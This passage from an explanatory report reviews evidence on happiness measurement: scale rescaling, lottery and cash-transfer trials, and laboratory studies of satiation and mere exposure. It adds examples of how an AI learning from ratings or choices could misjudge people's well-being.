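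Ratings may also stay flat because people become more satisfied but stricter about what deserves a high number. This change in what the points on a happiness scale mean to the person answering is called rescaling. The top of the ladder stands for "the best possible life for you". For a woman in 1959, that life might have included a washing machine and children who survived measles. Her granddaughter might expect both and reserve the top for something better.

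Prati and Senik write the two explanations as formulas. On the treadmill account,

rating = f(h(circumstances, aspirations))

and on the rescaling account,

rating = f(h(circumstances), aspirations).

Here h is how satisfied a person actually is, and f is how she turns that into a rating. In the first formula, higher aspirations make her less satisfied with the same circumstances. In the second, higher aspirations leave her just as satisfied but make her give a lower rating, like a teacher who now gives a B to essays that used to earn an A. Researchers can't observe h, so both formulas can produce the same ratings.

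Suppose a woman rates her life 7 in 1990 and 7 again in 2000, but when an interviewer asks her in 2000 about her life in 1990, she gives it a 5. Her second answer about 1990 is useful because she gave it on the same scale as her rating for 2000. To use it, Prati and Senik assume a simple form for the change in the scale:

rating = (h − k) / d

k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up since 1990, and d is the scale's width relative to 1990. In 1990, k is 0 and d is 1, so her satisfaction h is 7. If the whole scale has since moved up without stretching, her 5 gives 7 − k = 5, so k is 2 and her present rating of 7 corresponds to a satisfaction of 9 on the 1990 scale. If instead the bottom has stayed in place and the scale has stretched, 7 / d = 5, so d is 1.4 and her present satisfaction is 9.8.

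Two other explanations involve no improvement. Easterlin thought that when people rate their past, they recall their old circumstances but judge them by their current aspirations. She might remember her small flat and think she would rate her life a 5 if she lived there now, although she was happy enough with it at the time. The other explanation is that she misremembers.

| Why she now rates 1990 as a 5 | Satisfaction in 1990 | Satisfaction in 2000 |
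|---|---|---|
| She judges her old life by her new aspirations | 7 | 7 |
| Her scale has moved up by 2 points | 7 | 9 |
| Her scale has stretched by a factor of 1.4 | 7 | 9.8 |
| She remembers 1990 as worse than it was | 7 | 7 |

More ratings of the same two years would not tell an AI which row is right. It would need some other kind of evidence.

### Rebuilding fifty years of American happiness

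Prati and Senik applied this reasoning to surveys of Americans from 1959 to 2008. Each survey asked people where they stood on the ladder now and where they had stood five years earlier. In 1959 the average rating was 6.58, but in 1964 people rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92 on average. (These were different people, though each survey represented the whole country.) The same thing happened throughout the period. On average, people said they had moved up by 0.74 steps in five years, yet the average rating usually did not rise from one survey to the next.

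They grouped the surveys into ten five-year periods and attributed most of the difference between each period's ratings and later recollections of them to rescaling. They then chained these corrections together to express satisfaction in every period on the 1959 scale. If the scale only moved up, satisfaction roughly doubled between 1959 and 2008. If it only stretched, satisfaction grew about two and a half times, to an average of 17.2 on a ladder that originally stopped at 10. Either way, satisfaction grew about as much as income or broader measures of human development.

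Prati and Senik do not believe that Americans became twice as happy. Their method assumes that people do not adapt at all, while taking the raw ratings at face value assumes that people never change how they use the scale. They consider both assumptions implausibly extreme and think the truth is probably in between, which would mean that satisfaction rose by an amount they can't determine.

The method can also reveal declines. In Germany, people's ratings were higher in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in the years before. But Germans who were asked in 2022 to rate each of the previous years remembered 2020 as clearly worse. Ukrainians rated their lives about the same on average in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But in 2023 they remembered 2018 as much better, and the corrected series fell by about two steps. Someone whose city is being bombed may judge life by current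 standards and call it fairly good if the night is quiet and the electricity works.

### How much of this is bad memory?

The approach depends on people remembering their past satisfaction reasonably well, but Prati and Senik had earlier found evidence that people don't. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (Prati and Senik, 2022) analysed four surveys with more than 60,000 adults and found that people on average overstated how much their lives had improved and understated how happy they used to be. The paper described the mismatch between remembered and original ratings as a memory bias. In 2026, Prati and Senik attributed most of the same kind of mismatch to rescaling.

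Prati and Senik tried to remove the effect of memory. They asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives on the ladder and, two weeks later, to say where they had stood on it at the first interview. The remembered ratings were on average 0.12 points lower than the original ones. Since people's scales should hardly change in two weeks, Prati and Senik attributed the difference to memory alone and allowed for it in each five-year step.

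This assumes that the bias is no larger after five years than after two weeks. To test whether memory errors grow in one direction over time, they asked 557 people in Britain about their past income, and the average error was about the same for one year ago as for two. But memory for income is a poor guide to memory for happiness. People can look up an old payslip, and few have a belief about their lives that would lead them to remember their former salary as lower than it was. A belief that life gets better could increasingly distort memories of happiness over time.

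In the version where the scale only moves up, Prati and Senik estimate that it rose by 5.57 points over nine steps. Adding back their allowance for memory bias gives about 6.65 points, or 0.74 per step. So if bad memory makes people underrate their lives of five years ago by 0.74 points, it explains the entire rise and there was no rescaling. Prati and Senik tried values up to 0.6 and still found that satisfaction rose. A bias of 0.74 would be six times their estimate, but in a South African sample, remembered ratings were already more than 0.4 points too low after two weeks.

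The 2022 results also suggest that the bias depends on how people feel now. Happy people remembered more improvement than had occurred, while unhappy people exaggerated how much their lives had got worse. This could push the corrected series up in prosperous America and down in wartime Ukraine, the pattern Prati and Senik attribute to rescaling. But the effect would have to be very strong to account for a fall of two whole steps.

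Some evidence does favour rescaling. When Prati and Senik asked Americans directly, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, 38% said it was about the same and 20% said it was lower. In a British panel of 990 people, a set of life events such as getting a new job or paying off a debt explained about 3% of the variation in raw changes in satisfaction, but 10 to 11% of the variation in changes corrected for rescaling.

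This second result is less impressive than it sounds. If the scale only shifts, the corrected change is a person's current rating minus their remembered rating, adjusted by a small constant for memory. People gave both ratings in the same interview where they listed their life events. A man who has just told the interviewer about his promotion may conclude that he was less happy before it. His ratings would then fit his life events better than ratings from two separate interviews would, whether or not they were more accurate.

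Rescaling could also change how we interpret the results for individual events. The accident victims in the 1978 study rated their past happiness at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the controls. Brickman and colleagues put this down to nostalgia. But if the accident had lowered the victims' idea of a good life, they would have rated their present happiness too high, and their old lives would have looked unusually good on the new scale. Even the gap of 0.75 standard deviations would then understate what they lost.

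### Learning from ratings given years apart

An AI trained on raw ratings would treat a 7 as meaning the same thing whenever someone gives it. It would conclude from the Ukrainian surveys that people had got over the invasion, or had never minded it much. It might conclude from the American ones that fifty years of better medicine and higher incomes had been worth almost nothing. It would then undervalue any improvement that people come to take for granted. Parents who no longer worry about polio don't keep rating their lives higher because of the vaccine, but they would be much worse off without it.

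Something similar could happen with ratings of the AI itself. If users rate an assistant four stars out of five every year while it improves, they may be getting no more benefit from it, or they may just expect more before they give a fifth star. Whether the AI should trust a rating from someone who has learned to expect very little is partly a moral question.

Asking people to compare their lives now with their lives in the past avoids the change of scale, but makes the AI dependent on memory. Suppose it asks users every two weeks how much better or worse their lives are than two weeks earlier, and adds up the answers. If each answer were biased upward by 0.12 points, the AI would record a gain of about 3 points on a 10-point scale after a year in which nothing had changed, and could attribute the whole gain to its own actions.

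An AI can still learn something by checking which conclusions hold under different assumptions about how people's rating scales change. In German data from the 1980s, Prati and Senik found that becoming unemployed lowered satisfaction by 0.84 points in the raw ratings, by 0.74 if people's scales had moved, and by 0.50 if they had stretched. Because satisfaction fell in all three cases, an AI could be fairly confident that losing a job is bad for people. Having a child lowered satisfaction by 0.15 points in the raw ratings but raised it by 0.20 if scales had stretched, and had no clear effect if they had moved. An AI that used only the raw ratings would advise people against having children based on an untested assumption about what a 7 means.

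## Lottery prizes and cash experiments

Lotteries and randomized trials, unlike surveys, can show whether money itself makes people happier, because chance decides who gets it and who doesn't. Without the money, the two groups should have been about equally happy, so any later gap too big to be luck is an effect of the money.

### Swedish lottery players

The most precise lottery study is *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020). In 2016, Sweden's statistics agency surveyed people who had played between 5 and 22 years earlier. The 3,362 players who responded had prizes totaling $277 million after tax. The invitation didn't mention lotteries, so winners had no reason to feel obliged to say the money had made them happy.

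Lindqvist and colleagues compared players who had the same chance of winning. Comparing winners with the general public would be misleading, because people who play lotteries may be unusual and those who buy more tickets win more often. In one lottery, the researchers matched each winner of a large prize with four non-winners of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets that month. If a woman born in 1951 won with ten tickets, her controls were four other women born in 1951 who had ten tickets and lost. The remaining players had all won a scratch-card prize that put them on a television show, where a second draw decided how much they got. The researchers compared those who won the same type of prize in the same year under the same rules, so someone who won $10,000 could serve as a control for someone who won $400,000.

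Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were 0.016 and 0.013 standard deviations, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The difference between the effects on life satisfaction and happiness was statistically clear even though their margins of error overlap, because the same people answered both questions. A winner going through a divorce, for example, would probably give low answers to both, which adds noise to each estimate but largely cancels out of the difference.

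The effects showed little sign of fading. Among people who had played at least 11 years before the survey, the estimated effect on life satisfaction was 0.058. Only the effect on satisfaction with their finances seemed to shrink over time. The results rule out complete adaptation in how winners judged their lives, although early and late winners may differ in other ways, and the data would not show a rise in happiness that ended within five years.

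Earlier lottery studies mostly involved small prizes and few large winners. When Lindqvist and colleagues converted their results to effects per $100,000, one British study implied a gain in mental health of almost three standard deviations. In studies this imprecise, an effect usually reaches significance only when chance has greatly exaggerated it, so an AI that learned only from significant results would badly overestimate what money does. The small lead of the 1978 winners converts to 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, almost the same as the Swedish estimate for happiness.

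### Two prices for the same prize

None of the Swedish questions measured momentary affect directly. The happiness question began "All things considered", which encourages people to judge their happiness overall. The mental health questions came closer, since people reported how often they had experienced various good and bad feelings in the previous two weeks.

Suppose one AI maximizes life evaluation and another maximizes momentary affect, using the mental health result as its best available estimate. The first would expect a gain of 0.1 standard deviations to require about $270,000, and the second about $770,000. They could also give the same person opposite advice. For example, a man might gain $100,000 by selling his quiet flat and moving beside a busy road, where bad sleep would lower both his life satisfaction and his everyday mood by 0.025 standard deviations. The first AI would calculate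 a net gain of 0.012 standard deviations and advise him to sell, while the second would calculate a net loss of 0.012 and advise him to stay.

The second AI should be less confident, because the 95% confidence interval for mental health runs from about −0.018 to 0.044. If the true value were near the top of that range, it would also tell him to sell. More data could narrow the interval but could not settle which measure either AI should use.

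Lindqvist and colleagues found that satisfaction with finances statistically accounted for 73% of the effect on life satisfaction. One plausible reason for the gap between life satisfaction and mood is that people think about their bank balance when they judge their lives but rarely during everyday chores. If so, a winner is right that her finances are better, but an AI tracking her mood would mostly miss that improvement.

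### Gifts of $10,000

Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, studied an experiment in which donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries. The recipients became happier than a control group that got nothing. According to Basic Income Today's *Small study suggests money can buy happiness*, the three lower-income countries were Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, and the other four were Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Recipients in the lower-income countries gained three times as much happiness as those in the other four. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) note in a commentary, *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, that the effects lasted at least six months.

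Pinker reports in *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?* that, within a country, people earning $10,000 a year gained twice as much happiness as people earning $100,000. The logarithmic curve implies a much larger ratio. If recipients treated the gift as extra income for one year, it would add ln(2) = 0.69 units for the poorer person and ln(1.1) = 0.095 for the richer one, a ratio of about seven. Spreading the gift over many years would make the predicted ratio larger.

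The survey curve also seems too steep for poorer people. Among the poorest third of the Swedish players, lottery money had a smaller effect on wellbeing than comparisons between people with different incomes would predict. An AI that relied on the survey curve would still be right to give a fixed sum to the poorer person, but it could spend too much on reaching them. Suppose delivering a $10,000 gift to someone earning $10,000 cost three times as much as delivering it to someone earning $100,000. The extra expense would be justified if the gift improved the poorer person's wellbeing seven times as much, but not if it did only twice as much.

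Kaiser and Oswald raise a problem with all such ratios. Suppose a Kenyan recipient's rating rises from 4 to 7 and a Canadian's from 8 to 9. The Kenyan has gained three times as much happiness only if each step on the scale stands for the same amount. If people are reluctant to give a 9 or 10, the Canadian's single step could represent as large an improvement as the Kenyan's three. Random assignment shows that the money caused the higher ratings, but not how ratings relate to feelings. Kaiser and Oswald's instinct is still that Dwyer and Dunn's conclusion is correct.

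### Cash transfers in poorer countries

Many more trials have taken place in poorer countries. McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers*, combined 45 studies covering 116,999 people and found that the transfers had a small positive effect on wellbeing and mental health after an average of two years. They also found larger effects from larger transfers, whether size was measured in absolute terms or relative to people's previous income.

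*Cash transfers* (2020), an earlier version with 37 studies, put the average effect at 0.10 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 larger for each doubling of income and shrank by about 0.02 a year. At that rate, an effect of 0.10 after two years would disappear five years later, but few of the studies followed people for that long. Some of the decline may have come from people running out of money rather than getting used to having it.

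A meta-analysis by Romero et al. (2021) found average effects of 0.115 standard deviations in low- and middle-income countries and 0.067 in high-income ones. The difference arose partly because the poorer countries had more of the types of programme that work best.

Researchers in Kenya also tested whether people benefit more from the kind of help they prefer. In *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*, they measured how much cash each person considered as good as a chicken-farming programme, then randomly gave people either the programme or cash equal to its cost. Whether people got the option they valued more had no discernible relationship with their later wellbeing. An AI that used these stated trade-offs to choose between cash and the programme would have satisfied people's preferences without making them measurably happier.

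### Three years of monthly payments

In the best-known American trial, the research organization OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. A control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the larger payments were worth about 40% of participants' average household income before the trial.

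Recipients did better than the control group on several measures of wellbeing in the first year, but not in the second or third. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found the same pattern for stress, which was almost 0.1 standard deviations lower among recipients in the first year but no lower after that. Their estimate for the whole trial, which gave more weight to the later years, ruled out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations.

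This pattern fits hedonic adaptation, but Vivalt warns in *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard* that "it could be plenty of other things." Recipients may have expected the money to change their lives more than it did. Incomes also rose in both groups, which made the payments a smaller proportional boost: $12,000 adds 0.34 log units to an income of $30,000 but only 0.24 to one of $45,000. That would shrink the benefit by about a third, too little to explain why it vanished. OpenResearch's *How does unconditional cash affect health?* adds that food prices rose and pandemic aid ended. Those changes affected the control group too, so they can explain the fading only if they reduced the difference that extra cash made.

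The trial did not reproduce the gap between life evaluation and mood seen in Sweden. Vivalt reports no lasting gain in either life satisfaction or the balance of good and bad feelings, so an AI scored on either measure would have assigned the payments no value after the first year. But people still wanted the money, and Vivalt saw nobody turn it down, so an AI that learned from people's choices would have kept paying them.

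A German trial had very different results. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compares 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with about 1,600 others. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, lived alone and had below-average incomes. The payments raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations and mental health by 0.31, and these effects stayed roughly constant during the trial. In a 2026 update, Bohmann and colleagues report that 91% of the combined effect on mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose remained after the payments ended, based on the average of surveys taken 6 and 18 months later.

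If people automatically adapted to extra income within a year or two, the German gains should have faded too. Bohmann and colleagues think the results differed because the German recipients controlled the money themselves, whereas the American households averaged about three members. The Germans also had nearly universal health insurance and a stronger welfare system. They saved about a third of the payments, roughly €14,000 each by the end, while the Americans spent almost everything. Those savings might help explain why the benefits outlasted the payments.

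The size of the German effect is less certain than its direction. With only 107 recipients, chance could easily shift an estimate by 0.1 standard deviations. The researchers had also advertised the payments, so the control group knew it had missed out on €1,200 a month, and disappointment could have lowered its ratings. OpenResearch avoided this by telling applicants only that they might get "$50 per month or more". Bohmann and colleagues tested for disappointment and other biases and consider them unlikely explanations. Disappointment would have had to last more than four years to explain the final survey's results.

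Other trials in rich countries have mostly been discouraging. Miller and colleagues describe one in Massachusetts that paid $400 a month and found no difference in mental health, and another that paid new mothers $333 a month and did not reduce their stress. But *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026), a study of Black women in Georgia, reports less mental distress among recipients after both one and two years. An AI trained only on the OpenResearch trial would learn that the benefits of cash disappear after a year, while one trained only on the German trial would learn that they last. Neither could safely apply its result to a new group of people.

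### Comparing the effects with the curve

In Killingsworth's survey, momentary happiness rose by about 0.11 standard deviations for each unit of log income. The table uses this slope to predict the effect of each payment. The comparison is rough, since most of these studies measured mental health or general happiness rather than feelings in the moment. The Swedish row follows Lindqvist and colleagues in treating a $100,000 prize as about $6,000 a year for 20 years, and adds this to the players' median household income of $47,000.

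| Payment | Gain in log income | Predicted effect (SD) | Measured effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish prize of $100,000 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.016 for happiness, 0.013 for mental health |
| Transfer that doubles income in a poorer country | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| American payments | 0.32 | 0.035 | at most 0.028 for mental health |
| German payments | 0.38 to 0.74 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.31 for mental health |

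The American recipients and their partners worked less, and household income from other sources fell by about 28 cents for every dollar received. Allowing for that lowers the prediction to about 0.026, just inside the range that Miller and colleagues could not rule out. The first-year drop in stress was about three times the prediction, so the early success needs explaining as much as the later failure. The German effect was four to seven times the prediction.

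The Swedish result matches this curve well, but among the lottery players, the link between income and happiness was about three times as strong as the effect of the prizes. For life satisfaction, the two were similar. The Swedish link may be stronger than Killingsworth's partly because Lindqvist and colleagues averaged each household's income over 11 years, which smooths out unusually good and bad years. If an AI used survey data to predict a prize's effect on happiness, its estimate could therefore be about right or three times too high, depending on how the survey measured income and happiness.

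### Windfalls, stipends and raises

A lottery prize, a temporary stipend and a permanent raise can have different effects even if each begins with the same amount of money. If a household with an income of $30,000 gets $1,000 a month for three years and spends it all immediately, it gains 0.34 log units a year, or about 1.0 in total. If it wins $36,000 and spreads the money over 20 years, it gains only 0.07 units a year but about 1.4 in total, because smaller additions to spending are worth more per dollar. A raise of $1,000 a month that lasts 20 years adds about 6.7. The household could match the prize's total by saving most of the stipend, but the American recipients did not do this.

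People also know that a stipend will end. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial took on higher rents and monthly debt payments, which Miller and colleagues suggest they may have had trouble keeping up. By the third year, someone who had moved to a better flat might be dreading the end of the stipend. Her survey answers would then reflect her enjoyment of the flat, any adaptation to it and her worry about losing it. An AI that treated those answers as the effect of a higher income would undervalue a permanent raise, which has no end date.

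Bohmann and colleagues argue that regular payments limit adaptation and are easier to manage than a lump sum. In Sweden, however, Lindqvist and colleagues found clear benefits only among people who received their prize all at once. Those who won monthly payments for 10 to 50 years typically won more in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the payment schedule.

A raise differs from a lottery prize or a cash gift because people have to work for it, and none of these trials can show how any extra hours or stress would affect wellbeing. None of them took money away, either. Lindqvist and colleagues point out that losses may affect people differently from gains, and Kaiser and Oswald add that people generally feel losses more strongly. An AI that used the gain in wellbeing from a $10,000 gift to estimate the harm of a $10,000 fine would probably underestimate the harm.

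## Laboratory experiments on repeated pleasures

The cash trials could measure whether the benefits of money lasted, but jobs, rents and food prices were changing at the same time, so it was hard to tell why the benefits sometimes faded. In a laboratory, researchers can serve someone the same lunch or play them the same song repeatedly, and vary one thing at a time. These experiments show how much a person's rating of something depends on what they have just had. They mostly concern satiation, so they reveal little about how people get used to a higher income.

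### Going off one food but not another

Sensory-specific satiety occurs when a food someone has just eaten becomes less appealing relative to foods they haven't eaten. Edmund Rolls, an Oxford neuroscientist, discovered it while recording from neurons in monkeys. According to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, one neuron stopped responding to a sweet taste after the monkey had enough of it, and Rolls expected the neuron not to respond to any other food either. But when he pulled a peanut out of his pocket, it responded strongly.

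In *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, Rolls, Rolls and colleagues (1981) tested the effect in people. They asked 32 students to taste eight foods, such as chicken, chocolate and bread, and to rate each from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Each student then ate one of the foods for lunch until satisfied. Two minutes later, the students' ratings of the food they had eaten had fallen by 0.97 on average, and their ratings of the other seven by only 0.27. After 20 minutes, the drops were 0.83 and 0.26.

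In a second experiment, 24 students ate either sausages or cheese on crackers, rated the foods again, and then got an unexpected second course. Those who got the other food ate about twice as many calories in that course as those who got the same food again. This difference makes the ratings more believable, since students might have marked sausages down only because they thought they ought to be tired of them.

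The effect doesn't depend on a full stomach. Redden points out that liking can fall within a couple of minutes, which is too soon for digestion to be the cause. Barbara Rolls, who led the 1981 study, says in Hetherington (2020), *Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety*, that it also happens with foods with little or no energy. The effect spreads to similar foods, so a bowl of soup makes other soups less appealing. In the 1981 experiment, eating sausages lowered students' liking for chicken but tended to raise their liking for sweet foods.

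Suppose a canteen's AI records only what people choose for a second helping. Half the customers have just eaten sausages and choose cheese, while the other half have just eaten cheese and choose sausages. The choices split evenly, so a model that assumes fixed preferences would score both foods equally and predict that nobody cares which they get. Adding data on how full people are would not help, because both groups are equally full. The model would need data on what each person had eaten and which other foods are similar.

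### Songs, pictures and paintings

Enjoyment of music and images also falls quickly. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) gives figures from several experiments that used 100-point scales. The largest drop was 15 points, in liking for a song between ten seconds and one minute of listening, from a 2008 paper by Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis. In Chugani, Irwin and Redden's *Happily Ever After* (2015), enjoyment of paintings fell about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. In a 2015 study by Yang Yang and Jeff Galak, enjoyment of pictures from an online image search fell between 1.75 and 7.75 points over six 10-second viewings.

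Two of these figures need some care. Nelson, Meyvis and Galak later described the 2008 music as a looped fragment, which people would probably tire of sooner than a whole song. Curmei and colleagues attribute the larger drop to pictures with high sentimental value, but Yang (2014) had proposed in a dissertation abstract that sentimental value slows adaptation. The labels are therefore probably reversed, and a photo app that relied on them would avoid showing people the pictures they treasure most.

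Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life*, measured the decline in enjoyment over whole listening sessions. They asked 106 people to choose their three favourite songs from a list of 21. Some heard their top choice nine times, while others heard a random mix of all three. Within each group, some heard the songs back to back and others had a one-minute gap between songs.

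People preferred the mix when the songs came back to back, but preferred to hear only their favourite when there were one-minute gaps between songs. Enjoyment of the repeated favourite fell by an average of 3.00 per play without gaps and 0.58 with them, though the decline with gaps was not statistically significant. These numbers are presumably points on the 101-point scale, which would mean the favourite lost about 24 points over nine plays without gaps and about 5 with them. The paper calls them standardized, but a standardized slope in a regression with one predictor can't go below −1.

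An AI that logged only song titles and ratings would see the same person tire of a song in one session but not in another. It might attribute the difference to noise or a change of taste, even though a minute of silence accounted for most of it.

People also differ in how their enjoyment changes with repetition. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes three patterns, in which enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily or drops early. The average of the three could describe hardly anyone. An AI that used this average to decide when to change the music would interrupt some listeners who were still happy and leave others bored for several songs.

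### What changes the speed of satiation

*The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (Galak and Redden, 2018) divides the causes of that decline into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflections on what they have consumed. Reflection helps explain why satiation can change when the food or music stays the same.

In *Reducing Satiation* (2008), people eating jelly beans tired of them more slowly when the experimenters labelled the beans by flavour, such as cherry or orange, than when they called them all jelly beans. The flavour labels drew attention to the differences between the beans. However, *When promoting similarity slows satiation* describes cases in music, art and food where pointing out what the items have in common slows satiation more, because it leads people to think of the whole varied set together. An AI therefore can't assume that more specific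 labels will always keep people interested.

People satiate faster when they pay attention to how much they have consumed. Redden describes an experiment in which people who counted their swallows while eating lost enjoyment faster. In another, researchers manipulated a survey scale so that some people thought they had looked at a beach photo a lot. Those people enjoyed it less the next time, although everyone had looked at it for five minutes. A music app that shows a listener she has played a song 214 times might make her enjoy it less.

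Chugani and colleagues found that people tire more slowly of products that fit an identity they currently have in mind. For example, a woman who has just chatted with old university friends might enjoy her college mug for longer than usual.

Variety slows satiation, but a list of different items is not always varied enough. In the experiments in *Changing the Tune*, listeners heard many musical excerpts that expressed the same emotion. They never heard an excerpt twice, but they still came to like the excerpts less and preferred music that expressed a contrasting emotion. A recommender that avoided repeating songs could still bore a listener by playing forty different sad songs. If it treated each rating as a measure of the song alone, it would also underrate the songs that came last.

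Interruptions can help as well. *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions* (Nelson, Meyvis and Galak, 2009) showed 87 students an episode of the sitcom *Taxi*, with or without its original adverts. The students then compared it with another sitcom, *Happy Days*, on a scale from −5 to +5, with positive numbers favouring *Taxi*. The average was 0.92 for those who saw the adverts and −0.90 for those who didn't. A separate group who only read a description of the experiment predicted the opposite.

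Nelson and colleagues found that interrupting a four-minute cartoon with an advert raised enjoyment even when people liked the advert at least as much as the cartoon, so the cartoon did not seem better simply because the advert was worse. Interruptions did not raise enjoyment of videos that people don't tire of, or among viewers who are slow to tire, which supports the explanation that interruptions work by disrupting satiation.

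An AI that learned from the skip button would remove every advert. The sitcom is more fun than an advert for detergent, so each skip accurately reflects what the viewer prefers at that moment. But the AI would miss how the break affects the viewer's enjoyment of the next ten minutes. These results don't mean the AI should add adverts to everything, because the experiments were short and used programmes chosen to be fairly simple. The same break might make a tense film less enjoyable.

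### How enjoyment comes back

The time people need to recover from satiation varies greatly. A minute was nearly enough for the favourite song. Recovery is slower after a meal. *The time course of sensory specific satiety* reports that the drop in a food's pleasantness was largest two minutes after people ate it, and that the pleasantness of the best-liked food's taste and texture recovered only somewhat over the next hour. Redden describes a study in which people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks without tiring of it.

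Enjoyment can also fail to recover by itself. In a study by Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009), *Variety Amnesia*, people heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times, and Redden reports that three weeks later they still seemed to enjoy it less. They had heard plenty of other music in those weeks but didn't think of it unprompted. They enjoyed the song as much as ever only if the researchers first asked them to recall other musicians they had heard since.

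So a timer that resets a song's score after a day or a week would not work reliably. Memory doesn't fully explain satiation either. Redden cites evidence that people with amnesia become less sated by what they have eaten, but *Sensory specific satiety* notes that they still lose interest in the particular food they have just eaten.

### When familiarity raises liking

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the *mere-exposure effect*, in which people come to like something more just because they have encountered it before. This is the opposite of satiation, and in some experiments it is about as strong. In one that Curmei and colleagues describe, people repeatedly saw pictures of made-up products, and each extra exposure raised the attractiveness of a product's proportions by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. That is about 3% of the range, roughly what the favourite song lost with each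 back-to-back play.

The effect of repeated exposure depends a lot on how pleasant something is at first. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell various odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, but very pleasant and unpleasant ones did not. Similarly, Redden describes people who expected to like an unfamiliar yogurt less after eating it every day for a week, but came to like it more.

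*Headlines win elections* notes that the effect is reliable after about 10 exposures but can reverse for some things, especially after 30 or more. But in *Listen, Learn, Like!*, 21 listeners gave higher ratings to melodies they had heard 32 times than to ones they had never heard. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes one explanation for the reversal, which is that people first enjoy learning about something new and then get bored once there is nothing left to learn. If so, boredom should set in sooner with simple things.

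Some of the disagreement may come from when researchers ask for ratings. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* points out that mere-exposure studies usually show things repeatedly and ask for ratings only afterwards, whereas studies that find a decline ask for a rating each time. *Exposure Is Not Enough* also cites a meta-analysis in which mere-exposure effects were stronger when each exposure lasted less than a second.

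Together, these results suggest that liking is most likely to grow when people encounter something unfamiliar and fairly neutral in brief exposures with breaks between them. It is most likely to fall when people get long, uninterrupted doses of something simple that they already love. Asking for constant ratings might reduce liking further by making people think about the repetition. If so, an AI that requested a rating after every song would cause some of the boredom it recorded.

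### Wanting more of something pleasant

The rats without dopamine and the cocaine users in Robinson and Berridge's review show that wanting and liking can occur separately, but not how often they do so at ordinary meals.

In everyday satiation, wanting and liking usually both fall, as they did with the repeated stroking in *Touch Satiety*. After 50 minutes, people who had felt only the faster of the two speeds tested rated the stroking as neutral, so they had lost their enthusiasm for it but had not come to dislike it.

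Rolls and colleagues' food ratings suggest that wanting may fall further than liking. In their second experiment, students' liking for the food they had eaten dropped by 1.06 points, while the amount they wanted to eat dropped by 2.0. Both scales ran from −2 to +2, but their points had different labels, so the comparison is rough. In the first experiment, students who had eaten roast beef until they were satisfied still found it pleasant. Only four students ate the beef, but losing the desire to eat more of a food that still tastes good is a familiar experience.

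An AI that learned from choices would treat the students' refusing another slice as evidence that the beef had stopped tasting good. The mistake would be harmless here, since the students didn't want more, but it would matter if the AI also lowered its estimate of how much they had enjoyed the meal.

### Beyond the laboratory

Most of these experiments last between a minute and an hour, and nobody can safely extrapolate from them to longer periods. If a song that started at 80 points kept losing 15 points every 50 seconds, it would reach zero in under five minutes, yet people play favourite songs for years. Curmei and colleagues' closest example of a lasting possession is a sticker that students put on an everyday object. The students' happiness with it fell by 4.5 points in three days, but we can't infer from this how they would feel about a new house after three years.

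The stimuli, such as slightly dull cartoons, are also mild and have little in common with bereavement or a frightening debt. Researchers don't know whether pleasant and unpleasant reactions fade at different speeds. *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive* reports that only one of the earlier studies it reviewed detected a significant difference, and notes that the others may have been too small to find one. An AI that learned how fast people tire of jokes should not assume that they get used to insults at the same rate.

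Many of the participants were students, so some results may not apply to older people. Redden cites a study in which adults aged 45 to 60 tired of food in general but not especially of the food they had eaten. Apart from measures such as how much people ate, the evidence consists of ratings. Someone who rates a song 80 and then 70 may enjoy it less, or may have lowered the rating because they believe nobody could sincerely rate the same song 80 nine times.

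### Why first ratings mislead

Developers often collect ratings when people first encounter something, because that is when it is easiest to ask. These ratings overestimate later enjoyment when people satiate and underestimate it when mere exposure increases liking. The error varies between items, so an AI that relies on first ratings can rank the items incorrectly.

Suppose a listener rates song A 80 points and song B 70 on first hearing. Each back-to-back replay lowers A's rating by 3 points and B's by 0.5.

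| Number of plays | Latest rating of A | Average for A | Latest rating of B | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 68 | 74 | 68 | 69 |
| 9 | 56 | 68 | 66 | 68 |
| 17 | 32 | 56 | 62 | 66 |

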